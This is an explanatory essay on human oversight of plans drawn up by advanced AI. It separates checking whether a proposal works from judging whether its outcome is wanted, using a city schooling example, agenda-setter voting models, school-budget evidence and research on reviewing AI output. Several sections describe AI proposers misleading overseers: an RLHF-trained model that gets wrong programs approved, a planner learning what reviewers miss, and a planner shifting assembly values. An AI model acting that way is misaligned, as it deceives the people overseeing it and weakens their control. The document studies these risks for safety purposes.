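# Checking that a proposal will work and judging whether its outcome is wanted

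## What two questions must a veto holder answer about a proposal?

A veto is the power to reject a proposal. In its simplest form, the holder can accept or refuse a proposal but cannot write or amend one. Shareholders voting on a merger are roughly in this position. Researchers now study this arrangement in the context of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems may come to draw up plans that the people overseeing them could not have drawn up themselves. Those people would have to answer two questions about each plan: whether it will do what its proposer says, and whether they want that result.

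Suppose an AI planner working for a city proposes that each child learn at home from an AI tutor instead of in a classroom. The planner forecasts that average test scores will rise by ten points on the city's hundred-point scale, that schooling will cost 30% less, and that the children will grow up without classmates. The city's elected assembly can accept or reject the plan but cannot amend it. It could not, for example, ask for tutors in the morning and classrooms in the afternoon, even if every member would prefer that.

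The *proposer* is the person, body or AI system that draws up a proposal and knows more about it than the *veto holder*, who decides whether to accept it. Here the planner is the proposer and the assembly is the veto holder. The *status quo* is what happens if the assembly says no. It may differ from the present, since in five years the city's classrooms could have fewer teachers and higher bills than they have now. *Checking correctness* means finding out whether the plan would have the effects the proposer claims and no other important ones. *Judging desirability* means deciding whether those effects, taken together, are better than the status quo.

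Under the clause about omissions, the planner's description would have been incorrect if it had left out the loss of classmates, even with both figures exact. Because the planner disclosed that loss, judging it is up to the assembly.

### The two questions in notation

No planner can promise a single outcome, so it is better to think of a claim as a spread of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The planner might give an 80% chance that scores rise by at least five points and a 5% chance that they fall. Let *C* stand for the distribution of outcomes that the proposer claims will follow from the plan, *P* for the distribution that would really follow, and *S* for the distribution under the status quo. Let *V* be the value that the veto holder, on reflection, places on a distribution. The two questions are then:

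- Correctness: does *C* = *P*?
- Desirability: is *V*(*P*) > *V*(*S*)?

For the first question, *C* only has to be close enough to *P* that the remaining error could not change the decision. The veto holder also needs a forecast of the status quo, because "costs will fall by 30%" is a comparison, and a proposer can make the saving look larger by exaggerating what classrooms will cost. Checking correctness therefore covers what the proposer says about *S* as well as about the plan.

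The veto holder never sees *P* directly and has to rely on *C*. If *C* is inaccurate, the veto holder will be valuing a future that the proposal would not produce. This is a good reason to check *C* first, but the check gives no information about *V*.

### Four combinations

The claims can be true or false, and the outcome the plan would actually produce can be wanted or unwanted. That gives four cases, and the school proposal could be any of them.

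| Claims | Outcome | How it could happen with the school proposal |
|---|---|---|
| True | Wanted | Scores rise by ten points and costs fall by 30%. The city misses the classrooms but prefers what it has now. |
| True | Unwanted | Scores rise by ten points and costs fall by 30%. The city finds that a childhood without classmates is too high a price. |
| False | Wanted | Scores do not move. Costs fall by half, however, and the city is glad of the clinics and parks that it builds with the money. |
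| False | Unwanted | Scores drop, the savings go on paying adults to supervise children at home, and the children have no classmates. |

Suppose the assembly could perfectly check every proposal and reject those whose claims were false. This would eliminate both cases with false claims. In one of them, the city would lose clinics and parks it would have liked, though an honest proposer could describe that plan accurately and resubmit it. The assembly would be left with a plan that does exactly what the planner said, but still would not know whether the city wants it. Every measurable fact could be the same in the two remaining cases. They differ in how much the city cares about children growing up together, and a better audit of the planner's forecasts would not reveal that.

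An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Of 100 proposals, 50 are truly described and wanted, 20 are truly described and unwanted, 10 are falsely described and wanted, and 20 are falsely described and unwanted. An assembly that accepts everything ends up with 40 unwanted plans. If it has a perfect check and accepts whatever passes, it accepts 70 plans, of which 20 are unwanted. Now suppose the planner becomes completely honest but puts forward the same 100 plans. The check removes nothing, and the assembly again ends up with 40 unwanted plans. It now has an accurate account of each plan, but this helps only if it judges whether it wants the outcome. If it treats a passed check as a reason to approve, it will accept more unwanted plans from the honest planner than it did from the dishonest one.

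### Verification and validation

Software engineers have asked a similar pair of questions for decades. In 1984 Barry Boehm put them in a form that the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. In verification, engineers ask "am I building the product right?", and in validation they ask "am I building the right product?" The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) traces "verification" to the Latin *veritas*, truth, and "validation" to *valere*, to be worth. *The Difference Between Verification and Validation* (Easterbrook, 2010) reproduces an explanation, first drafted for NASA in the 1990s, that verification helps to show that software is of high quality but will not ensure that the system is useful.

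Collofello's *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation* (1988) gives a reason why even a mathematical proof leaves this gap. A proof of correctness shows that two descriptions of a product are equivalent, typically that the program matches its formal specification. Nobody can call the product correct unless the specification reflects exactly what the users expect. In the school proposal, the planner's claims serve as the specification. A proof that the tutors would deliver ten points and a 30% saving would show only that the plan matches the planner's own description.

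People have not always used "verification" and "validation" to separate the two questions. Collofello warned that the terminology was confusing, and defined validation as evaluating finished software to make sure that it is free from failures and complies with its requirements. Under that definition, once the requirements are written, validation is another check of a product against a document, and it doesn't cover whether anyone should want what the document describes. By 1993, the National Research Council reported, practitioners no longer tried to sort their activities into verification and validation. That probably does little harm when engineers and customer agree on what the software is for, but it would be a bad habit for an assembly whose members disagree about the purpose of schools.

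AI safety researchers have adopted the engineers' vocabulary. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting, defines verification as providing justification or guarantees that a system meets its specification, and validation as ensuring that both the specification and the final system meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society". Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), still treats the two as separate areas of research. Society is a much less definite customer than the ones Boehm's engineers had, and *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) lists as an open problem what "correct" alignment with human values would look like.

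Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, divides the questions slightly differently. The normative problem is to decide what an AI system's target should be. The epistemic problem is to find out what people want and what consequences actions will have. On this division, a survey of the city's parents is a factual matter, like the forecasts of test scores, and only how much the survey should count is left to judgement. In the terms used here, the survey is evidence for judging desirability, but Großmann is right that collecting it is a factual inquiry. Großmann also argues that success at one level of the alignment problem does not guarantee success at the next. Likewise, a proposal can pass the check and still have an unwanted outcome. The paper's larger thesis, that no one can solve alignment in general, is much more contestable, and the distinction does not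 depend on it.

### Where the comparison with software fails

A customer can usually try a product and send it back. Collofello describes engineers building a prototype to test a statement of requirements before the real product exists, and Boehm's *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* lists "perform continuous validation" as the second principle. When the customer dislikes something about an early version, the engineers change it. Much of what software engineers know about building the right product comes from repeating this process many times.

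The assembly has no such loop. It votes once, before the plan takes effect, and cannot alter the plan. If the planner offers a pilot scheme, the assembly could learn a good deal about costs and something about scores from a year of home tutoring in one district. It would learn much less about what it is like to reach eighteen without ever having had a classmate. If the city adopted the plan and later changed its mind, it could reopen the classrooms, but too late for the children who had already grown up.

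Buying software also tends to leave the customer's needs mostly unchanged. But a city that has raised a generation with home tutors may have different ideas about what children need, and a proposer able to foresee this could be shaping the values the city will later use to judge the plan.

Some software is more like the school proposal because it can't be tried out first. Nobody could return the Space Shuttle's flight software halfway through an ascent, so NASA paid outside contractors to examine it independently of the companies that wrote it. One of them, Intermetrics, concentrated on the ascent and descent phases. Without a trial run, the engineers had a very hard problem of correctness, but almost no problem of desirability, because everyone wanted the crew to go up and come down safely. The assembly has no trial run either, and it must judge both whether the proposal will work and whether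 its outcome is wanted.

### Why advanced AI raises the two questions

People have always had to approve plans made by others who knew more than they did. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives one reason to expect this to happen much more often. It describes how humans could lose control to AI without a takeover or a coordinated grab for power, whereas most accounts involve a sudden takeover.

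Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures now serve human preferences fairly well because people steer them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%, so the economy depends on people as both workers and customers. In their scenario, AI systems become better and cheaper than people at one job after another. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are represented. When people lose influence over one system, they also lose influence over others, as when companies use economic power to influence policy and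 public opinion. Eventually people can no longer meaningfully direct resources or affect outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could be irreversible.

This argument is a series of plausible steps more than a body of evidence, and one step is especially hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues say that implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it absent. For the same reason, nobody has measured how much would go wrong without it. But the argument is worrying even if not every step holds, and the school proposal shows how an ordinary decision could form part of the process. Today the city's schools depend on teachers, who can object to a bad curriculum, strike, or quietly ignore an instruction they think foolish. If home tutoring replaced them, the assembly would keep its formal authority over schooling but lose several thousand people who had been exercising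 judgement inside the system, and it would consider the planner's next proposal without them.

A veto is about the least influence that people could keep in such a world. They could use it without matching the AI systems at planning or having their own ideas about what to do next. In the simplest bargaining model, a veto holder who judges proposals correctly never ends up with a result worse than the status quo. But a veto is an explicit form of influence, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken as systems come to need people less, so it might not survive the pressures they describe.

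Whether people should keep even this much became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken against this prospect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its story. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a particular task.

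The school proposal involves both sides of Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing. The planner has combined teaching children fractions, which is a task, with deciding whether a city's children grow up together, which is closer to governing, and the assembly cannot vote on them separately.

It is also not enough for the assembly to keep holding votes. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that a person whose job is to approve a decision that a computer has already made may add only "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. They say meaningful oversight requires understanding the system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact, and how the whole responds to change, and they tie this understanding to the ability to detect failures. An assembly with this understanding would be well equipped to check the planner's forecasts. But if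 the tutors worked exactly as the planner described, there would be no failure to detect, and the members would still have to decide whether they wanted children to grow up that way.

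## What does a veto protect, and how do errors break that protection?

In many American school districts, a superintendent proposes next year's budget and the residents vote on it. If they reject it, the district falls back on the amount the law provides. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled this kind of vote in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, and their model also describes the assembly's position.

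If several people could put budgets to the vote, spending would tend towards the median voter's preferred amount, because a majority would prefer that amount to any other. A superintendent who alone can make proposals faces no competition, so voters cannot simply hold out for the budget they want. Romer and Rosenthal call this person the agenda setter, and assume that the setter knows what the voters want and prefers the largest budget that will pass. The motive need not be selfish, since a superintendent may believe that the community needs more schooling. An AI planner could likewise mean well and still want far more home tutoring than the city does.

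### The school proposal on a line

Suppose the planner can propose moving any share of the city's teaching to home tutors, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (all of it). The status quo is 0. The assembly's first choice is 4, and the planner's is 10. The assembly dislikes each step away from 4 equally, in either direction.

The status quo is four steps from the assembly's ideal, and so is 8. The assembly therefore prefers anything between 0 and 8 to the status quo, and rejects anything above 8. At exactly 8 it is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters vote yes, so the assembly accepts when the planner proposes 8.

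The assembly has gained nothing from this. It would have much preferred 4, but the planner had no reason to offer 4 when 8 would pass. The veto did keep out 9 and 10. A veto holder that judges correctly accepts only what is at least as good as the status quo, so it can't end up worse off than if it had rejected everything. Whether it ends up better off depends on what the proposer wants. A planner whose ideal was 5 would propose 5, and the assembly would get nearly everything it wanted.

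The limit is easy to derive. Call the assembly's ideal *a* and the status quo *q*, with *q* below *a*. The assembly accepts an outcome *x* above its ideal as long as *x* is no further from *a* than *q* is:

*x* − *a* ≤ *a* − *q*, which gives *x* ≤ 2*a* − *q*.

With *a* = 4 and *q* = 0, the limit is 8. A bad status quo helps the proposer because lowering *q* by one raises the limit by one. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department offers three voters a replacement for an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a new one so expensive that all three would have preferred to spend less.

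### Three ways to get 10 accepted

The planner wants 10, which the assembly would reject if it judged correctly. An error of any of three kinds could change that.

The planner could falsely claim that a plan will move 80% of teaching to tutors when it will move all of it. The assembly expects an outcome of 8 and accepts, but it gets 10. That is six steps from its ideal, whereas rejecting the plan would have left it four steps away.

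The assembly could also fail to imagine the outcome. In this case the planner says truthfully that all teaching will move, and every member believes it. An audit of the planner's claims would find nothing wrong. But the members all grew up with classmates, so they imagine a child's week at 10 as something like a week at 8, with a classroom still in it. They accept 10 because of this mistake and lose the same two steps.

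Finally, the assembly's ideal could move from 4 to 5 before the vote. Since 0 and 10 are then both five steps away, the assembly accepts 10, knowing exactly what it will be like. It is no worse off than under the status quo by its new values, but two steps worse off by its original ones. Calling this an error means judging the outcome by the original values. That would be unfair if the members had simply thought harder about schooling and changed their minds, but it is more reasonable if the planner moved their ideal to get the plan through.

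For the false claim and the failure of imagination, it took an error of two steps to get 10 accepted, but a one-step shift in the ideal was enough. The table gives the general rule and also covers a mistake about the status quo.

| What goes wrong | Highest outcome the assembly accepts | Size needed to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2*a* − *q* | Not possible |
| The outcome seems *e* steps lower than it is | 2*a* − *q* + *e* | 2 steps |
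| The status quo seems *s* steps lower than it is | 2*a* − *q* + *s* | 2 steps |
| The ideal rises by *d* steps | 2*a* − *q* + 2*d* | 1 step |

A shift in the assembly's values affects its comparison of the proposal with the status quo twice as much as an equally large mistake about the outcome. When the assembly's ideal moves from 4 to 5, the proposal becomes one step closer and the status quo one step further away, whereas a mistake about the outcome changes only how close the proposal seems.

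A planner might still find it easier to deceive the assembly than to change its values, for example if moving the assembly's ideal by one step took three times as much effort as exaggerating by one step. The errors also add up. If the ideal rises by half a step and the outcome seems one step lower than it is, the assembly accepts 10. Each error might be small enough to escape notice.

A veto holder is especially likely to be mistaken about the status quo when the proposer knows more about what will happen after a rejection. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) extends the model to a setter who alone knows this for certain. The proposal is then itself evidence that voters should take into account. An unusually ambitious plan might mean that the classrooms are in worse shape than the assembly realised, or that the planner wants the assembly to think so.

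### What depends on the assumptions

Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter has one favourite level and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side. The factor of two depends on a further assumption, added here to simplify the arithmetic, that the assembly dislikes too much and too little equally. If the assembly instead minds each step above its ideal twice as much as each step below, its limit is 6 instead of 8. To get 10 accepted, the planner would need a mistake of four steps about the outcome, or a shift of about 2.7 steps in the ideal. A shift in the ideal still has more effect than a mistake of the same size about the outcome, but only one and a half times as much.

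A single line is also a simplification. The real plan changes test scores, costs and children's friendships at once, and a planner could offset a loss in one with a gain in another. With several dimensions, there is no single upper limit to calculate. But the guarantee still holds, because it requires only that the veto holder correctly compare the whole outcome with the status quo.

More importantly, treating the assembly as one person hides the losses of outvoted members. If three members have ideals of 2, 4 and 6, a proposal at 8 passes two to one because the members at 4 and 6 accept it. The member at 2 is now six steps from the ideal, compared with two under the status quo. A majority veto protects whoever is in the majority, so the people whom the outvoted member represents can end up much worse off even if nobody makes a mistake.

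### Repeated proposals

Once the assembly has accepted 8, 8 becomes the status quo. The assembly's ideal is still 4, so it rejects 9 and 10 as worse than what it has. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that no higher proposal can pass when the status quo is already at or above the median voter's ideal. If the assembly judges outcomes correctly, the planner can go further only by waiting for the assembly's ideal to move past 8, or by moving it there. An ideal of 8.5 would let 9 pass, and an ideal of 9 would let 10 pass.

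The veto kept the city from going above 8. The assembly would now like to go back to 4, but a veto doesn't let it propose that, and the planner won't propose it.

Small steps are safer for the assembly than one large step, provided its values don't change. If the planner first proposed 3, the assembly would accept, and the most it would accept next would fall from 8 to 2 × 4 − 3 = 5, because each improvement gives it more to lose. But this reverses if living with tutors makes people want more tutoring. With a status quo of 3, the assembly's ideal would only have to rise from 4 to 6.5 for the planner to get 10.

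### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal had an unusually good test in Oregon, where each school district could spend a certain amount without a vote. This fallback grew by 6% a year from a base related to the district's spending in 1916, which superintendents in 1971 could not change. It varied widely between districts and was zero in many. If proposers competed with one another, the fallback should have made no difference to spending. If superintendents were using it as a threat, districts with a low fallback should have spent more.

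In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. The average first proposal was $957 per student. They estimated that a fallback budget below about $211 per student was too little to keep schools open, and that proposals were 14.3% higher in districts just below this threshold than in districts just above it. In some districts, schools had closed for several months after voters rejected the budget.

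They also found that voters behaved as if state aid, which averaged $229 per student, did not exist, and that this raised proposed spending by roughly 30%. Voters who overlooked the aid made two of the mistakes in the table, underestimating both the proposed budget and the money schools would have if it failed. On the simple line, overlooking the same amount on both sides would raise the limit by twice that amount, just as a shift in values does. The measured effect was smaller, about one extra dollar of spending for each dollar of aid, with a further 14.3% in districts where voters wrongly believed that the fallback was below the threshold.

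Rejecting the first proposal usually did little to lower the next one. Voters in 69 districts approved the first proposal. Of the 42 districts that rejected it, 16 then voted on exactly the same proposal and three on a slightly higher one. Only ten got a cut of more than 2%. All 42 eventually passed a budget, four of them on the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues suspect that more parents voted as closure approached, and that some people who had voted no changed their minds.

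A later change in the law gives more direct evidence that the fallback matters. From 1987 to 1990, an Oregon district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as much as it had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited superintendents' ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with something worse. This result is hard to attribute to lasting differences between districts, which might explain the 1971 comparison.

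Other results are more mixed. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* also reports that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks and implicit threats of closure to get more than voters wanted from 1981 to 1986. But it finds that these districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar, whereas in 1971 aid had added to spending. Voters' failure to notice state aid may therefore have been specific to the earlier period. In 544 New York districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small districts' proposals were closer to what the median voter wanted.

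This evidence does not show that proposers take everything the model would allow. Superintendents lost 42 of 111 first votes, so they evidently did not know exactly how much voters would accept. An AI planner that could predict the assembly's votes more accurately would come closer to that limit.

### Formal and real authority

The assembly in the model compares every proposal with the status quo. A real assembly may lack the time or knowledge to do so. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often little control over what it does.

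In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is worth pursuing. A principal who succeeds picks the project that suits the principal best. One who fails approves whatever an informed agent suggests, because some projects would be very damaging and picking blindly is too risky. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and it is rational as long as the two parties' interests overlap enough for the agent's favourite to be better for the principal than doing nothing. The principal approves every project that goes ahead, but often doesn't choose it. If the principal becomes informed in 20% of decisions and the agent in 90%, the agent's choice prevails in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) and the principal's in 20%. In the other 8%, neither is informed and no project goes ahead.

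The assembly is weaker than this principal, because even when it knows exactly what it wants, it can only reject proposals. It would also have too many decisions to make and too little time for each, which are among the conditions that Aghion and Tirole expect to shift control towards the agent. They do see a benefit in looser control, because agents work harder to find good projects when they expect less interference from their superiors. That matters for a division manager, but it is much less clear that an AI planner would need the encouragement.

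The assembly could recover some of the lost control by rejecting any plan whose important claims the planner had not proved. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar rule. If one of the agent's possible projects would harm the principal, and the agent can prove which one it is, an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent rules that project out. The assembly's rule would work better for claims about costs than for claims about childhoods, since nobody can prove that a city's residents will be glad their children grew up without classmates.

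*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system which chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still give final approval. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that review has force only if reviewers have adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that they must be able to see objections as well as evidence and to ask for further checks. It also warns that explanations and confidence scores from an AI system have not reliably improved how well people and machines perform together. A planner that attached a long justification to every proposal might therefore leave the assembly no better able to judge it.

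### When saying no costs too much

A veto holder may fully understand a proposal and dislike it, yet be unable to reject it without serious harm. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, asks how people could permanently lose influence even if researchers knew how to build powerful AI systems that shut down when told to. One answer, headed "Human veto is uncompetitive", is that if competition is strong enough, organisations that ever shut down their AI systems lose out to organisations that never do. Either the people in charge keep their veto formally but stop using it, or fully automated organisations replace theirs. GideonF adds that even without this competition, shutting down may become ruinous once daily life depends on AI systems and the old methods can no longer replace them.

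In the agenda-setter model, this kind of pressure makes the status quo worse. Suppose neighbouring cities adopt home tutoring, and a city that refuses will lose employers and taxpayers to them. If rejecting the plan, which once meant keeping today's classrooms, is now as bad for the assembly as a point two steps below 0, the limit rises from 8 to 10. The assembly accepts 10 without making any error. The veto still guarantees an outcome no worse than rejection, but this guarantees much less than before because rejection has become worse.

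GideonF's argument is an interim sketch, published to invite criticism, and it depends on strong competition, which it assumes. A city could probably keep its classrooms for years before the losses became unbearable, whereas a trading firm that switched off its AI systems might not last a month. Rejecting one plan also does much less damage than shutting down the planner. In a comment on the post, David Manheim objects that people already lack this kind of control, since even a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably make a company turn off a data centre. His objection is a fair warning against comparing the future with an imaginary past, but it gives no reason to think that vetoes will become easier to use.

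Coordination between cities could change the outcome considerably. GideonF compares the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two cities each get 3 if both reject home tutoring and 1 if both accept it, while a city that accepts alone gets 4 and one that rejects alone gets 0. Each city does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so both accept and get 1. If they could make a binding agreement to reject, both would get 3. Neither would lose employers to the other by rejecting, the status quo would return to 0, and the assembly's limit would return to 8.

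The cities would have to make such an agreement while they still could. GideonF expects resistance from people who profit from the automated system, and points out that AI systems may do much of the negotiating, with attitudes to risk and bargaining that their developers fixed early on. An agreement also wouldn't correct the assemblies' own mistakes. If both cities believed that 10 would feel like 8, neither would see any reason to hold the other to its promise.

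## What can checking establish about a proposal?

An assembly that could never design a school system might still be able to check someone else's design, because checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a few minutes by confirming that every row, column and block contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged.

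In computer science, a yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given such evidence. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

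The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has pointed out, however, that NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so it is not evidence that checking is easy in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial, since a program that prints one word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a program might search for an exception to an unproved conjecture and stop when it finds one. To know whether it halts, a reviewer would have to settle the conjecture.

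People who produce something can stay within what they understand, but a reviewer has to assess whatever others submit. Assembly members who could competently run a small school might be unable to tell whether a plan with thousands of linked changes to tutoring software, staffing and budgets would work.

### Sending a proposal back

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a reviewer can refuse the hard cases. If someone submits a program that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, the reviewer can ask for one that obviously halts. The assembly could similarly reject any plan whose effects it cannot verify and wait for a simpler one. Christiano added that checking is easier than producing in many everyday cases. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often expose fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into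 it.

Wentworth answered that this is only because nobody expects reviewers and investigators to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write one either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching each problem. Whether checking is good enough therefore depends largely on how much harm one missed problem can do. If a reviewer overlooks a mistake in a paper, other researchers may find it later. The assembly has less room for error, because one mistaken approval could cause a generation of children to lose their classmates.

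By refusing the hard cases, the assembly would also lose every good plan that is too complicated to simplify, and the status quo would continue while it waited. Each new round would also take up its time. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code than over code written by people. That increase is modest, but software reviewers can ask for a particular change, whereas the assembly could explain why it had rejected a plan but would leave the planner to decide what to alter.

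### Effects that nobody mentioned

The assembly knows what to measure to check whether home tutoring will cut costs by 30%, but the claim that it will have no other serious effects doesn't specify what to look for. A single overlooked serious effect would refute that claim, but to confirm it the assembly would have to consider everything the plan might change, from parents' working hours to how children learn to settle quarrels.

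A pilot scheme would help, but it could miss some harms. Suppose 300 children spend a year with home tutors and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the harm affected one child in a hundred, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the assembly could be fairly confident that it affects fewer than one in a hundred. But in a city with 50,000 schoolchildren, a harm affecting one in two hundred would still reach 250 children. The calculation also assumes that somebody looked for the harm and that it appears within a year.

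Reading the planner's documents more carefully may not help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, point out that a real reference in a scientific paper and an invented one can look alike, so a checker who reads only the paper cannot tell which it is. More generally, if two cases leave the same record but call for different verdicts, no monitor that reads only that record can be right about both. Adding more monitors that read the same record makes no difference. Somebody has to look outside the record, for example by searching for the cited work. The assembly could send its own inspectors to watch children being tutored, but it would need some idea of what they should look for.

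*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that buyers have this problem with most of the things they own. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any household object would reveal flaws that the buyer would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't know to look for these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth offers no systematic evidence for this and concedes that it would take a lot of resources to test. One commenter had the opposite experience and mostly found clever ideas when learning more about popular products. Even if the commenter is right about products, the same may not apply to the assembly, because buyers have had many chances to compare products and the assembly has never chosen a kind of childhood before.

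Christiano's best answer is that reviewers can get help. A security flaw in a program may be very hard to find, but it is usually easy to confirm once somebody else has found it. A second AI system could therefore search the planner's proposal for omissions and report them to the assembly, which would only have to check particular objections. Wentworth countered that people would tend not to notice when this fails, and that juries are notoriously unreliable at deciding between two lawyers' arguments. Christiano replied by citing a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople can recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone points them out.

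How much a second system would help the assembly depends on the objection. Members could easily check whether many parents would have to give up work to supervise their children. They would still find it difficult to check whether adults raised this way would struggle to trust strangers, even after someone had suggested it. If the second system reported no omissions, the assembly would need to know how good it was at finding them.

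### When the proposer learns what passes

Suppose a planner submits 1,000 plans, of which 10% are sound. A plan is sound if the planner's claims about it are correct. A reviewer passes 95% of the sound plans and 5% of the unsound ones, so 95 of the 100 sound plans pass, along with 45 of the 900 unsound ones. Although the reviewer judges 95% of each kind correctly, only 95 of the 140 approved plans, or 68%, are sound.

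Now suppose the planner learns what the reviewer tends to miss and gets half of the unsound plans through. The reviewer still passes 95 sound plans but now passes 450 unsound ones, so only 17% of the approved plans are sound.

In general, if a fraction *b* of plans are sound, and the reviewer passes a fraction *t* of the sound ones and *f* of the unsound ones, the share of approved plans that are sound is

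*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When sound plans are rare, this share depends heavily on *f*. For 95% of the approved plans in this example to be sound, the reviewer could approve only about 0.6% of the unsound ones.

A planner might get an unsound plan approved without learning anything about the reviewer. If it keeps revising a rejected plan, and each unsound version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Sending plans back therefore has a further drawback, because each new version gives the reviewer another opportunity to make a mistake. Reviewers should do better than this if they remember what was wrong with earlier versions, and may do worse if they get tired.

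In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training AI systems. Developers using RLHF reward a model for answers approved by people or by a program that imitates their judgements. Wen and colleagues trained a small language model to write computer programs and rewarded it when a program passed two simple tests, because human reviewers often relied on such tests. Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 30% of its programs before training and 48% after. If the other figures in the invented example stayed the same, this increase would reduce the share of approved plans that are sound from 26% to 18%.

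The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become less careful. But these programs were harder to read, and the incorrect ones often passed every test the students tried. In a separate experiment with questions about long texts, training raised the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted from 41% to 65%.

Nobody had told the model to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the trained model misled reviewers far less often, so the reward was the main cause. The percentages are now mostly of historical interest, since the models were tiny by current standards and the reviewers had little time. But any proposer that learns from its reviewers' approval still has an incentive to mislead them.

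More recent studies suggest that people still miss many mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. The instructions warned that the supplied tests covered only basic functionality, and in some tasks the agent made a mistake that these tests did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

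Participants went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those their extra checks were general, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. A participant could try any number of ordinary charges without noticing this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the mistake but failed to recognise it.

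Participants fixed 28% of the hidden mistakes before they saw how their first three programs had done, and 51% afterward. Feedback may have helped, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed. The assembly would seldom get feedback this quickly, since it might wait years to learn whether an approved plan had worked. There was also weak evidence that alertness fades. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could easily be due to chance.

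Clearer explanations do not necessarily help people check answers more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display for an AI agent that answers questions by searching the web. The display listed what a correct answer required, which assumptions the agent had made, and where to find the evidence. Twelve people used both this display and a plainer one. They identified wrong answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average compared with 271. Their overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference that means little with so few people. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. In another of the team's studies, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

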